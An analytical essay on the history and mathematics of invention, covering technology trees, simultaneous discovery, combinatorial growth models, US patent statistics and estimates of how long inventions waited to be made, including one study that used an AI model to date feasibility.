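The average number of prerequisites per technology, found by dividing connections by technologies, rose from 1.1 to 1.17 to 1.33 within about a year because Fortier-Dubois kept adding links. He added about 700 technologies and 1,300 connections, or nearly two connections for each new technology. The rise therefore doesn't show that inventions came to depend on more earlier ones, as a similar rise between the technologies of 1800 and those of 1900 might.

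The early count of 1,700 links was also close to the minimum, since joining 1,550 nodes into a single connected graph takes at least 1,549. Many nodes must have had one recorded prerequisite or none. Readers of the first version noticed that the gas turbine had no predecessors, although it depended on earlier work on turbines, compressors and heat-resistant metals. The tree can show that one technology depended on another, but the absence of a link is very weak evidence that there was no dependence.

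### Whether the steps get shorter depends on the chain

We can use the dates in a chain to calculate how long each step took. The table compares three chains. The first two and most of the third come from Fortier-Dubois's examples.

| Chain | Dates | Years between steps |
|---|---|---|
| Glass blowing, Geissler tube, electron, thermionic diode | about 50 BC, 1857, 1897, 1904 | about 1,900; 40; 7 |
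| Revolving gun, Colt revolver, photographic revolver, movie camera | 1597, 1836, 1874, 1891 | 239; 38; 17 |
| Silk, viscose, cellophane, Scotch tape, graphene | about 6500 BC, 1892, 1908, 1930, 2004 | about 8,400; 16; 22; 74 |

The first two chains look like clear cases of compression. In the third, the steps get longer after the first. Viscose is an artificial silk, cellophane comes from a very similar process, and Scotch tape was originally a strip of cellophane with glue on it. Physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004 by peeling layers off graphite with sticky tape, 74 years after Scotch tape went on sale.

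The choice of end point matters as much as the choice of chain. The first chain stops in 1904, when it looks most impressive. If we extend it to the triode, an amplifying tube invented in 1906, and then to the electronic computer ENIAC, completed in 1945, the next two steps take 2 and 39 years. The number of nodes matters too, because adding one in the middle of a step always creates two shorter steps. Technology trees usually cover recent periods in more detail, which makes recent steps look shorter even if the pace of progress hasn't changed.

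Averaging over every link in the tree would avoid the need to pick a chain, but links from recent technologies are bound to be short on average. In 2026, a technology invented in 2006 can't have a descendant more than 20 years younger than itself, while one from 1906 can have a descendant 120 years younger. Similarly, a compiler working in 2000 couldn't have recorded the long step from Scotch tape to graphene. A fairer measure would be the share of new technologies in each period that had a descendant within 20 years, leaving out those less than 20 years old. That comparison would still need a tree with about the same proportion of its links missing in each period.

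None of these steps is an invention lag, either. An invention becomes possible only when the last of its prerequisites arrives, so the lag should be measured from the most recent one. The Geissler tube came 1,900 years after glass blowing, but it also needed a good vacuum, and Geissler had built a better vacuum pump only two years before the tube, in 1855. Tape likewise wasn't the last prerequisite for graphene to arrive. Measuring lags with a tree would require a nearly complete set of prerequisites for each invention, and an average of 1.33 is surely far short of that.

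### What the links add to a dated list

The tree shows connections between technologies that a list would not, such as the one between the loom and the computer. In the eighteenth century, inventors in Lyon developed punched cards while trying to automate silk weaving. The cards led to the Jacquard loom around 1800, which later inspired Charles Babbage's designs for a mechanical computer. In 1890 the United States census used Herman Hollerith's machines to process data on punched cards, and Hollerith's company was an ancestor of IBM.

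Links also make it possible to judge a technology's importance without relying wholly on a compiler's opinion. Modis had to assume that all his milestones were equally important. With a graph, one can count a technology's descendants, meaning every node that can be reached by following links forward from it. By this measure the Geissler tube, a toy that few compilers would list among the great inventions, is far more important than many famous machines. However, the measure favors older technologies, the opposite of the usual recency bias, because they have had more time to gather descendants. Stone tools will always score well, and anything invented last year will score close to zero.

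Counting the tree's nodes per century, however, is no better than counting the entries on any other list. The first several hundred technologies came from a Wikipedia timeline of inventions, so the tree began with whatever Wikipedia's volunteer editors had thought worth including. Months into the work, when he believed he had all the most important technologies, Fortier-Dubois found he was still missing the compass and semiconductors. His additions in 2026 included paint, which is tens of thousands of years old. Any graph of inventions per century drawn from the tree would change as he filled more of these gaps.

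Fortier-Dubois writes that nobody can work out the next big technology by extrapolating from the tree, just as knowing political history doesn't reveal current events in advance. A complete and accurate tree in 1930 would have shown Scotch tape at the end of a branch about silk and packaging, with nothing pointing towards the physics of carbon or graphene. A tree contains only the combinations that worked, and far more have failed or never been tried.

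### Whether the tree makes history look predetermined

Critics of *Civilization* often complain that it presents technological progress as a single path to a known destination. In the game, every society follows the same tree, and each advance always has the same prerequisites. Fortier-Dubois accepts the criticism but thinks it applies mainly to choices designers make so that a game works. His site's description, quoted in beSpacific's *Historical tech tree*, says that his tree has assumptions too, "but different ones".

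One difference is that his tree records what happened once, without implying that it had to happen that way. Many of its links are inspirations, and an inventor who lacked one inspiration might have found another. Even a graph made only of strict prerequisites leaves the order of inventions largely open. Suppose there are two independent chains of ten inventions each. The order within each chain is fixed, but the twenty inventions could still be made in 184,756 orders.

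A prerequisite makes the next step possible but does not guarantee it. The physics and engineering behind the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before Charles Townes combined them, according to Construction Physics' *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*.

### Simultaneous invention

The main argument for a fixed course of technology is that different people often invent the same thing. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The list includes calculus, the discovery of oxygen, natural selection and the telephone. (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts that Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office.

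Kelly (2010) quotes Ogburn and Thomas's question: given the railway and the electric motor, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" Kelly concludes that if history were rerun, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order. As further evidence, he notes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that some trends, such as Moore's law, have kept to their course despite attempts to change them, and that ancient peoples on separate continents made their inventions in a similar order.

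The list supports a weaker conclusion than Kelly's. Most of its entries are scientific or mathematical discoveries, and only 13 belong to its group of mechanical inventions. Adams and Le Verrier both found Neptune because the same planet was there to be found, whereas two engineers who face the same problem may build quite different machines. Some cases are also far from simultaneous. Ogburn and Thomas credit the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about 1,800 years apart. Two discoveries so far apart suggest that someone would eventually have found the principle, but they are not evidence that it had to be found at a particular time.

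A bigger problem is that Ogburn and Thomas collected only the cases that fitted. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy points out that such lists show several people can have the same idea, but not how often they do. Measuring that would require starting from all inventions, including those that only one person made. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* reports Clancy's tentative estimates that about 2 to 3 per cent of scientific discoveries are simultaneous, and that an invention has perhaps an 8 per cent chance that someone will reinvent it within a decade. Potter notes that the evidence on inventions varies greatly between studies.

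These percentages are lower than one would expect if most inventions could have been made by anybody, but they probably understate how replaceable inventors are. Once an invention is public, most rivals stop working on it, so a second inventor who would have succeeded a few years later never appears in the data. The true chance that someone else would have made the invention within ten years is likely to be above 8 per cent, though nobody knows by how much.

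Even if it were close to 100 per cent, this would show only that the next step was nearly certain after all the earlier steps had happened. Bell and Gray lived in the same country, knew the same telegraph equipment, and had both been trying to send several messages along one wire at the same time. Their race is therefore weak evidence about whether a world without the telegraph would have had telephones. Ogburn and Thomas themselves take the railway and the motor as given in their question. The sociologist Robert Merton states the condition more carefully in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, where he argues that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. That attention depends on what a society needs and cares about, which no technology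 tree includes.

Fortier-Dubois's tree can't help settle the matter, because it normally shows only the first of several independent inventions of the same technology. It includes later ones when the versions had different consequences, as with writing, which was invented separately three or four times.

### Societies that developed apart

A better test of whether history would repeat itself is to compare societies that had no contact with one another. The Americas and Eurasia were almost completely separate for more than ten thousand years before 1492, yet people in both developed farming, pottery, cities, metalworking and writing. These similarities are the best evidence for Kelly's view.

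They also differed in ways that a player of *Civilization* would find odd. The Inca governed an empire of millions with a large road network, and they used knotted cords instead of writing. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small figurines, but nobody there built carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. Matthijs Maas, who studies technology governance, gives further examples in *No True Scotland*. The people of Cahokia, near modern St Louis, built a powerful and complex society without writing, and Pacific islanders learned to navigate with charts made of sticks.

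The order could also differ. In Japan, people made pottery thousands of years before they farmed, whereas in the Near East farming came first. But bronze never came before copper, because bronze is mostly copper. These cases roughly fit a graph of strict prerequisites, in which the order is fixed where a later technology physically needs an earlier one and can vary where it doesn't.

Maas anticipates the reply that such cases are irrelevant because these societies were not properly technological civilisations. He objects that counting only societies that developed certain technologies makes it circular to say that all civilisations developed them. A more serious reply is that only the path to the Industrial Revolution matters, and the other paths were dead ends. But scholars disagree about what the Industrial Revolution required, so nobody can yet say which nodes another society could have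 skipped. If the key was cheap coal, few earlier inventions outside mining were essential. If it was the exchange of ideas among inventors, the printing press and its prerequisites were essential. If it was a whole set of manufacturing techniques, such as iron casting and standardised parts, much more of the tree had to be in place.

The abstract argument that technology could have taken many paths starts from the number of ways to combine what is known. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy uses the 272 named equations listed on Wikipedia as a rough count of the regularities a technology could use. Each can be used or not, so there are 2²⁷² combinations. Construction Physics' *Technology as a Search Problem* notes that this is more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the universe. If inventors have tried only a tiny fraction of these combinations, a different history could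 have led them to entirely different technologies.

That number is less impressive than it looks because, as Clancy himself points out, almost all of the combinations are presumably useless. If the useful region is small, inventors may end up there whatever route they take. People can also probably discover the same regularities in nature by many paths. According to the Progress Forum's summary, Clancy concludes that a different history would have changed the timing, order and details of technologies but led to similar broad kinds.

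This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, but the evidence is much better for early technologies than for late ones. The comparison between the Americas and Eurasia covers farming, cities and metalworking, but not steam power, electricity or computing, because trade and conquest had already connected the continents by the time those were developed. There is therefore only one history to study for the two centuries in which compression looks most dramatic.

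## Why a larger stock of technologies might speed up invention

The links in a technology tree suggest one reason invention might accelerate. If inventors make new technologies by combining existing ones, each invention gives later inventors one more part to work with, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts.

The economist W. Brian Arthur made the best-known case for this view in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). He argues that every technology combines components, that each component is itself a technology, and that every technology ultimately uses some natural phenomenon. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (Fink and Teimouri, 2019) gives the example of GPS, which combines satellites, receivers and atomic clocks. Atomic clocks contain lasers, microwave cavities and vacuum chambers, and GPS has become a component of guided missiles and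 earthquake monitors.

Arthur and Wolfgang Polak tested the idea on a computer in 2006. Their program wired simple logic circuits together at random and kept any that did something useful. It eventually produced circuits that could add eight-bit numbers, but only because it had found simpler useful circuits first.

Combining old technologies into new ones speeds up invention only if the number of inventions people make depends on the number of combinations available to them. Otherwise, a society could build every new technology out of two old ones and still produce only one a year.

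### A hundred ideas, two at a time

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman built a model of economic growth on this assumption. He compared researchers to plant breeders, who cross existing varieties to get new ones. His example was Edison, who tried thousands of materials as a light bulb filament before finding one that worked. Once the bulb existed, inventors could combine it with other things to make desk lamps and headlights.

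Clancy illustrates the model with round numbers in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. The example starts with 100 ideas. Each can pair with 99 others, which makes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Most of these are worthless (Clancy's example is chicken ice cream), but if 1 per cent are useful, researchers who test every pair find 49 new ideas, rounding down, and then have 149. These form 11,026 pairs, of which the researchers have already tested 4,950. The remaining 6,076 yield another 61 ideas, for a total of 210. The table continues the calculation.

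| Round | Ideas at start | New pairs to test | Useful new ideas | Ideas at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 149 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 61 | 210 |
| 3 | 210 | 10,919 | 109 | 319 |
| 4 | 319 | 28,776 | 288 | 607 |
| 5 | 607 | 133,200 | 1,332 | 1,939 |
| 6 | 1,939 | 1,694,970 | 16,950 | 18,889 |

For the first three rounds the stock grows by 40 to 50 per cent a round, which looks like ordinary exponential growth. It then nearly doubles in round 4, triples in round 5 and grows almost tenfold in round 6.

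Each new idea can pair with every idea already in the stock. If there are N ideas and a share p of pairs are useful, each new idea leads to about pN further ideas. When N is greater than 1/p, this number is greater than one and each round of discoveries is larger than the one before, much as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person. In Clancy's example the threshold is 1/0.01, or 100 ideas, which is the number he starts with. The 49 ideas of round 1 lead to 1.2 further ideas each, those of round 2 to 1.8 each, and those of round 5 to nearly 13 each.

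If the initial stock is only 40 ideas and 1 per cent of pairs are still useful, the first round adds about 8 ideas, the second 3 and the third fewer than 2. Invention stops at around 55 ideas, when researchers have tested every pair. With 60 ideas, the number of discoveries per round falls from 18 to fewer than 10, and begins to rise only once the stock has passed 100. The same rule can therefore produce stagnation, a long lull or an explosion, depending on the initial stock and on p. Nobody has measured p for real technologies. If only one pair in a million is useful, discoveries per round would begin to rise only once the stock had passed a million technologies.

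### What it costs to test a combination

The figures in the table hold only if researchers can test every pair. Clancy supposes that each test costs $1 million. The gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States in 2020, about $21 trillion, would then pay for 21 million tests. Round 6 would cost about 8 per cent of GDP, and round 7, with 177 million new pairs, would cost more than eight times GDP.

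Weitzman's main conclusion is that this is where the limit lies: people run short of the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones long before they run short of possible ideas. In simplified form, let H be the number of untested pairs, R the amount spent on research, and π the chance that a pair succeeds, which rises with the amount spent on it. Then

new ideas = H · π(R/H)

While H is small, researchers can afford to test every pair properly. π is then close to its maximum, and new ideas increase in proportion to H. When H becomes enormous, there is very little money for each pair, and at such low levels π is roughly proportional to spending, say c·R/H. The two Hs cancel, which leaves

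new ideas = c · R

From then on, the pace of invention depends on how much a society spends on research and how many ideas it gets per unit of spending, c, and no longer on the number of combinations. If c is constant and research takes a fixed share of a growing economy, the result is steady exponential growth. Growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine, and can increase without limit if they become easier to combine. The model doesn't predict which will happen, though falling research productivity would suggest that growth will stop.

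In Weitzman's model, ideas are either useful or useless. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones lets their quality vary and finds that even a combinatorial explosion may then produce only steady growth, because improvements become rarer about as fast as the number of combinations grows. If quality follows a bell curve, for example, half of new combinations beat a technology of average quality, about one in six beats a technology one standard deviation above average, and fewer than one in three million beats a technology five standard deviations above average.

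Jones (2022) counts possible recipes by treating each ingredient as either in or out, so N ingredients make 2ᴺ recipes. If recipe quality follows a bell curve, the best of K recipes is about √(2 ln K) standard deviations above average, or √(1.39N) for 2ᴺ recipes. Going from 100 ingredients to 400 multiplies the recipe count by a 91-digit number but only doubles the quality of the best recipe, from about 12 to about 24 standard deviations above average. If the number of ingredients grows at a constant percentage rate, the quality of the best recipe grows at half that rate.

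This assumes that inventors can pick out the promising recipes without paying to examine the rest. Clancy points out that if they had to pay for every recipe they examined, progress would slow, since no research budget grows as fast as the number of recipes. He also describes an intermediate model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in which researchers get worse at searching as the number of possibilities grows, and progress slows but never stops.

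Experienced inventors surely skip most of the useless combinations. *The Language of Innovation* gives some evidence that combination isn't random. It applies machine learning to patents sorted into about 7,000 technology categories, and successfully predicts which pairs of categories will appear together for the first time. But skipping obviously bad combinations is much easier than sorting all 2ᴺ possible ones for free, so Weitzman's assumption that testing costs something seems closer to the truth.

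### A long plateau and a sudden rise

Inventors don't have to combine things in pairs. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, study an equation that allows combinations of any size. It comes from a 2018 paper by Koppl and others, including Kauffman:

M(t+1) = M(t) + Σ αᵢ · C(M(t), i), with i running from 1 to M(t)

M(t) is the number of different goods or tools at step t. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i goods out of M, so ten goods give 45 pairs and 120 triples. αᵢ is the share of sets of size i that lead to something new in one step. It gets smaller as i rises, because larger combinations are harder to find and test. Σ adds up the contributions from single goods, pairs, triples and so on. A set of one stands for an inventor who modifies a single existing good.

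The main example starts with ten goods. At each step, a single good has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a new one, a pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance, a triple has a 1 in a million chance, and so on. Adding these chances over all combinations of M existing goods gives an average of 1.01ᴹ − 1 new goods per step. With 10 goods, a new one appears about every ten steps. With 100 goods, about 1.7 appear per step, with 500 about 144, and with 1,000 about 21,000.

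The expected time until the number of goods becomes infinite is 242 steps. By the same formula, growing from 10 goods to 100 takes about 195 steps, growing from 100 to 1,000 takes 47, and all further growth takes less than a hundredth of a step.

Very little of the early growth comes from combining goods. When there are ten goods, about 96 per cent of new ones are modifications of a single good, and the stock grows by about 1 per cent a step. Combinations of two or more goods become the main source of new ones only when there are around 127 goods. In this model, a society could spend most of its history improving tools one at a time, with almost no sign that growth would later explode.

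Steel and colleagues also let goods disappear, as harness shops and buggies did after the car arrived. When each good had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing at each step, seven of their ten simulated histories exploded and three ended with no goods at all. They also prove that if goods never disappear, an explosion in finite time is certain as long as sets of some size larger than one have any chance of producing something new. This is a strong mathematical result, but it also means that the explosion follows from the equation they wrote down.

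The model's result depends on αᵢ staying the same however many sets there are. A thousand goods make about half a million pairs and 166 million triples, and people would have to try all of these as thoroughly as their ancestors tried the 45 pairs that ten goods make. In the model, the same pair can also keep producing new goods forever, whereas in Clancy's example researchers test each pair once.

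Steel and colleagues compare the shape of the model's curve with that of world GDP over the past two thousand years, which is flat for a long time and then rises sharply, but they do not fit the model to data. They acknowledge that a change in outside conditions, such as mass production and international trade, could have caused the rise. The comparison is also weak evidence because an ordinary exponential has the same shape on such a chart. Clancy reports that Koppl and his co-authors argue from the same equation that an industrial revolution had to happen somewhere at some time, but this follows only if the constants in the equation really were constant.

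### When old technologies drop out

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, ask under what conditions combination leads to infinity at a finite date. Leaving out a constant, their equation is

dN/dt = μ · N^(k(1−γ))

Here N is the number of inventions, dN/dt is the number of new ones per year, and μ sets the overall pace. Each new invention combines k earlier ones. The exponent γ describes how fast inventions become obsolete. If γ is zero, inventors use old and new inventions equally. If γ is one half, an invention followed by 10,000 others is a tenth as likely to be used again as one followed by 100.

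Growth reaches infinity at a finite date if the exponent of N is greater than 1, which requires

k > 1/(1 − γ)

Growth reaches a singularity only if γ is below one half for inventions that combine two earlier ones, or below two thirds for those that combine three. With k = 2 and no ageing, the rate of new inventions is proportional to N², which gives the same hyperbolic growth that von Foerster found in world population. With k = 2 and γ = ½, the exponent is 1 and growth is exponential, which is too slow to produce a singularity.

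The outcome changes if inventions age more sharply, losing a fixed percentage of their usefulness each time a new one appears. Inventors then effectively draw on a fixed number of recent inventions, about 500,000 in a numerical example from Solé and colleagues, who call the growing mass of forgotten inventions a "black hole". Growth looks hyperbolic until the stock reaches about that number, after which the number of new inventions per year levels off, so no value of k produces a singularity. As with a logistic ceiling, nobody could predict the slowdown from early data.

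This result depends on measuring age by the number of later inventions and not in years, so a burst of invention makes older technologies obsolete faster. Suppose instead that technologies lose a fixed percentage of their usefulness each year, whatever else people invent. If E is the stock still in use and δ is the yearly loss, pairs give

dE/dt = μE² − δE

which still runs to infinity if E ever exceeds δ/μ. Obsolescence therefore rules out a singularity only if it keeps pace with invention. That is plausible for components such as computer chips, where each generation replaces the last, and much less so for screws or glass.

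### Two centuries of patents

*Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea of combination on all United States patents from 1790 to 2010. The Patent Office gives each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make it novel. There are about 161,000 codes, and they are quite specific. One covers superconductors that work above 30 kelvin and are used in measuring or testing devices. When the office introduces a code, it also applies it to earlier patents, so the definitions are consistent over time.

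Seventy-seven per cent of the patents have at least two codes. The share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12 per cent by 2010. About 60 per cent of patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used, and the rest reused an old one. This split stayed nearly constant for almost two hundred years.

New codes increased as fast as patents until about 1870, then slowed sharply. About 150,000 had accumulated by the late nineteenth century, and fewer than a tenth of today's codes have been added since. Inventors have therefore relied almost entirely on new combinations of existing kinds of technology. Some of the slowdown probably comes from how the patent office draws its categories, since a broad enough category can include a radically new machine. But Youn and colleagues still provide the best evidence for Arthur's claim, because their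 data cover millions of inventions that nobody selected for their importance.

The patent evidence for acceleration is much weaker. If the supply of combinations determined the rate of invention, patents should have increased much faster than the codes available to combine, and should have slowed when new codes became scarce. Patents did grow faster than codes, but they grew exponentially before 1870 and roughly exponentially afterwards. Most possible combinations also remain unused. The 161,000 codes make about 13 billion pairs, while roughly eight million patents, 60 per cent of them with new combinations, make about five million combinations of any size. Most of the unused pairs are probably worthless, but if even one in a hundred is worth trying, inventors have far more than they can test. In Weitzman's model, adding more components then makes no difference.

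New combinations also tend to span a narrower range of technologies than they used to. After the Second World War, about 30 per cent of patents with several codes took them all from the same broad class of technology. By 2010 the figure was about 50 per cent. The Yale economist Songyuan Teng asks whether recombination crowds out fundamentally new ideas and slows progress, or whether a growing number of combinations sustains it. The patent codes are consistent with either answer, because they show that a combination is new but not how much it is worth.

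Patent evidence on how fast technologies age is also mixed. Valverde, Solé and colleagues found in *Topology and Evolution of Technology Innovation Networks* that inventors cite a patent less as it gets older. Yet 89 per cent of technology codes appear in patents filed after 2000, and almost no code goes unused for more than seven years. Individual designs go out of date, but the kinds of technology they belong to remain available. Solé's condition for a singularity could therefore hold if one counts kinds of technology, but fail if one counts designs.

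### A singularity in the patent count

In *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014), an earlier version of their work, Solé, Amor and Valverde fitted a hyperbolic curve to the total number of US patents. The curve that best fit the data after 1980 had a singularity in 2027. The number of new patents per year rose roughly with the square of the total, as expected if any two inventions can combine.

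Solé and colleagues found other patterns in earlier periods. During the Industrial Revolution, new patents rose in proportion to the total, which is exponential growth. From then until the 1990s, they rose only with the square root of the total, which is slower than exponential. Anyone who holds that combination drives growth has to explain why it had so little effect for most of the twentieth century, when there was far more to combine than in 1850. Solé and colleagues mention the world wars and the Great Depression, and they warn that deciding which part of the series to fit is far from simple.

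The forecast has since failed. The Patent Office issued patent number 8 million in August 2011 and number 12 million in June 2024, a 50% increase, while the fitted curve rises more than fourfold over the same period. The 2016 version of the paper leaves out the fit and states that the model is not meant to reproduce the patent series.

Two of the same researchers had also worked on the earlier study with Valverde and colleagues, which covers patents from 1976 to 2005. In that study, the cumulative number of patents rises in proportion to time raised to the power 1.45, so its percentage growth rate falls and there is no singularity. The two results differ partly because the earlier study starts counting from zero in 1976. Since the patent series can yield either a singularity or a falling percentage growth rate depending on where the count starts, it can't settle which is right.

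The number of patents also depends on things other than invention. Congress created a specialised appeals court for patents in 1982, which strengthened patent holders' position, and later court decisions made it easier to patent software and business methods. Firms in some industries began to collect patents as protection against lawsuits. More than half of all US patents up to 2010 date from after 1980, when the growth looked hyperbolic, and there is no good way to tell from the count alone how much of the increase came from extra invention.

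### Words, recipes and drugs

Fink and Teimouri tested a different part of Arthur's theory, the claim that finished technologies make good components for new ones. They used three existing lists of combinations that work: 38,970 English words made from 26 letters, 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients, and 1,363 drug therapies made from 901 drugs. For each list, they calculated how many items a person could make, on average, from a random handful of components. They then turned one combination, such as the letters *a* and *d*, into a single new component and repeated the calculation.

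A ready-made component saves inventors from having to find its parts separately, but it also adds one more thing to search through. The researchers compare this to children gluing Lego bricks together. Gluing wheels to axles helps, but gluing together bricks that rarely belong in the same toy clutters the box with pieces that are seldom useful.

Among combinations of up to five parts, only 3.4 per cent helped for words and 0.015 per cent for recipes. For drugs the share was 44 per cent, so helpful combinations are not always rare. In all three collections, 97 to 99 per cent of the helpful combinations were complete words, recipes or therapies, not fragments of them. When Fink and Teimouri turned the most helpful pair into a component, twenty times in succession, the number of items a person could make rose by a factor of between 2 and 28.

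This fits Arthur's theory well, but part of the result may come from the counting method. Once a complete recipe counts as a single component, drawing that component is enough to make the recipe, whereas a fragment makes nothing on its own. The collections also have no dates. The word "bad" contains "ad", but nobody formed it by adding a *b* to "ad". So the test shows that finished items would be useful building blocks, but not that people built later items from them or did so faster as the stock grew.

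### What a dense technology tree can show

A tree with many links per technology is good evidence that inventors build on earlier inventions, but it doesn't show how fast new inventions appear. If every technology in a tree has two parents, the number of links per technology is the same whether the technologies appeared one a year for ten thousand years or half of them appeared in the final decade.

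The growth rate has to be estimated from the dates of the technologies. If the number of new technologies per year rises in proportion to the number already in the tree, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of that number, combination may be driving growth as the pair model requires. Smus's tree doubles fairly steadily, so it looks more like exponential growth, as do the patents before 1870. Only the patents after 1980 fit the squared pattern, and changes in the law affected those patents most.

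Because a tree contains only the combinations that worked, it also leaves out the share of combinations that work and the cost of testing them, the two quantities on which Weitzman's model depends. Two societies could have identical trees even if one had to run a hundred times as many failed experiments.

The growing number of codes per patent suggests that the number of prerequisites per technology is rising. Even if that rise is real, it could either speed up invention or slow it down. In Solé's equation, a higher k makes a singularity more likely because each invention draws on more of the stock. But an inventor who needs ten components has to know about all of them and can't start until the last one exists.

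## How long inventions wait to be made and then to be used

When all the components exist, somebody still has to make the invention, and then other people have to adopt it. The delay before invention is harder to measure, because nobody records when an invention becomes possible, and technology trees list too few prerequisites to work out the date from them.

For *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?* (2026), Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, asked an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, when a skilled team could first have built each of 190 major inventions. He got dates for 166.

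### How soon people made 166 inventions

Potter used two dates for each invention: a "plausible" date, by which a skilled team might have made it, and a later "straightforward" date, by which the team could have made it without great difficulty. For 90 per cent of the inventions, the straightforward date is within 50 years of the actual date. Thirty inventions have a gap of more than a century, and 29 of them date from before 1900. Of the 60 inventions made after 1900, 75 per cent have a gap of ten years or less.

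The plausible and straightforward dates can be far apart, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about when an invention "became possible". If 90 per cent of the straightforward gaps are 50 years or less, only about 17 can be longer, so the 30 gaps of over a century must be measured from the plausible date. The two dates are therefore more than 50 years apart for at least 13 inventions.

Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* uses the aeroplane as its typical case. Powered flight needed an engine that was light for its power, and such engines arrived around 1880. A team could have flown in the late 1880s at the earliest, about 15 years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The blog concludes that people make most useful technologies quite quickly once they can.

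It also lists as exceptions the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete, which came very late, and the Jacquard loom and canning, which came fairly late. The first stethoscope, from 1816, was a tube of rolled paper, and craftsmen could have made a wooden one in antiquity.

These results depend on the judgement of an AI model whose training data include the real date of nearly every famous invention, which may bias its estimates towards those dates. The historical record could also bias the comparison between periods. Historians know in detail which alloys, tools and theories went into a twentieth-century invention, so it is easy to find a prerequisite that arrived only a few years earlier. They know much less about medieval inventions, and if nobody has noticed the crucial prerequisite, the invention seems to have been possible for centuries before it was made. According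 to Marginal Revolution, Potter published his full prompt and the output for each invention, so historians can at least dispute the dates one by one.

The list also ends in 1970, so it can't show whether waits have shortened since then. Like any such list, it contains only inventions that somebody made. If something has been possible since 1800 and nobody has thought of it yet, it has already waited over two centuries without appearing in any data. The historian David Edgerton complains in *Invention*, a chapter of *The Shock of the Old*, that we have histories only of some of the inventions that later succeeded.

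### Whether inventors became quicker

Even if Potter's dates are right, the observed lag could shrink without inventors becoming any quicker, because more things became possible recently. If most opportunities are new, most inventions will come from new opportunities, so the average lag will be short. Similarly, the average age at death is low in a fast-growing population, even if life expectancy hasn't changed, because most people are young.

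Let the number of opportunities that open each year grow at rate g, and let each open opportunity have the same chance h of being found in any year. Among the inventions of a given year, consider those that became possible *a* years earlier. Fewer opportunities opened back then, by a factor of e^(−ga), and only a fraction e^(−ha) of them would still be waiting. The number of inventions with a lag of *a* years is therefore proportional to

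e^(−ga) · e^(−ha) = e^(−(g + h)a)

and the average lag is

mean observed lag = 1/(g + h)

If each opportunity for an invention has a 1 per cent chance of being taken up each year (h = 1 per cent), the average opportunity waits 100 years. The average lag among the inventions actually made is 91 years when the number of opportunities grows by 0.1 per cent a year and 25 years when it grows by 3 per cent, although inventors are equally quick in both cases.

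The table adds two faster rates of discovery and shows what share of inventions would come within ten years and what share would take more than a century.

| Growth in opportunities (g) | Yearly chance of being found (h) | Mean observed lag | Within 10 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 91 years | 10% | 33% |
| 3% | 1% | 25 years | 33% | 2% |
| 3% | 5% | 12.5 years | 55% | under 0.1% |
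| 3% | 11% | 7 years | 75% | under 0.001% |

The first two rows come close to Potter's figures for very long waits. About 27 per cent of his inventions from before 1900 waited more than a century, against one in 60, or just under 2 per cent, of the later ones. Faster growth in opportunities alone could explain that fall.

It is much worse at explaining why 75 per cent of later inventions came within ten years. If h stayed at 1 per cent, opportunities would have to grow by about 13 per cent a year to produce that figure. They would double every five and a half years, and the number opening each year would rise about 8,000-fold between 1900 and 1970. Neither patents nor technology trees show growth anywhere near that fast. If opportunities grow at 3 per cent a year, h has to be about 11 per cent, which cuts an opportunity's average wait from 100 years to nine.

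So the ten-year figure is some evidence that discovery sped up, but it is weaker than it looks because a moderate dating error could also produce it. If g is 3 per cent and h is still 1 per cent, 75 per cent of inventions come within 35 years of becoming possible. If an AI model dated every opportunity 25 years too late, those 35 years would appear to be ten. An error of that size is quite conceivable, since the plausible and straightforward dates for some inventions are more than 50 years apart.

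No single value of h fits both of Potter's figures for the later inventions either. If h were 11 per cent, waits of over a century would almost never happen, but one of the 60 inventions waited that long. The most likely reason is that h varies greatly between inventions, with most found quickly and a few overlooked for generations.

### When a long wait needs explaining

In The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, proposes why some inventions wait longer than others. He counts the wait only from when an invention is technically possible and has a market at a price people will pay. Technical possibility depends on science, components, materials and manufacturing methods. Korean printers had movable type before Gutenberg, but Crawford thinks it had little effect because there was no such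 market.

Potter asks what a skilled team could have built, which is mainly a question of technical feasibility. Some of his longest gaps may therefore be periods when an invention was feasible but lacked customers.

Crawford also insists that an invention has to be practical, which can shift the date from which the wait is counted by centuries. In another essay, *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, he cites an analysis that found James Watt's steam engine produced a quarter of a million times as much torque (turning force) as the aeolipile, a small steam-driven turbine from the first century. The aeolipile was therefore no use for industrial work, though some people take it as evidence that the Romans could have had steam power.

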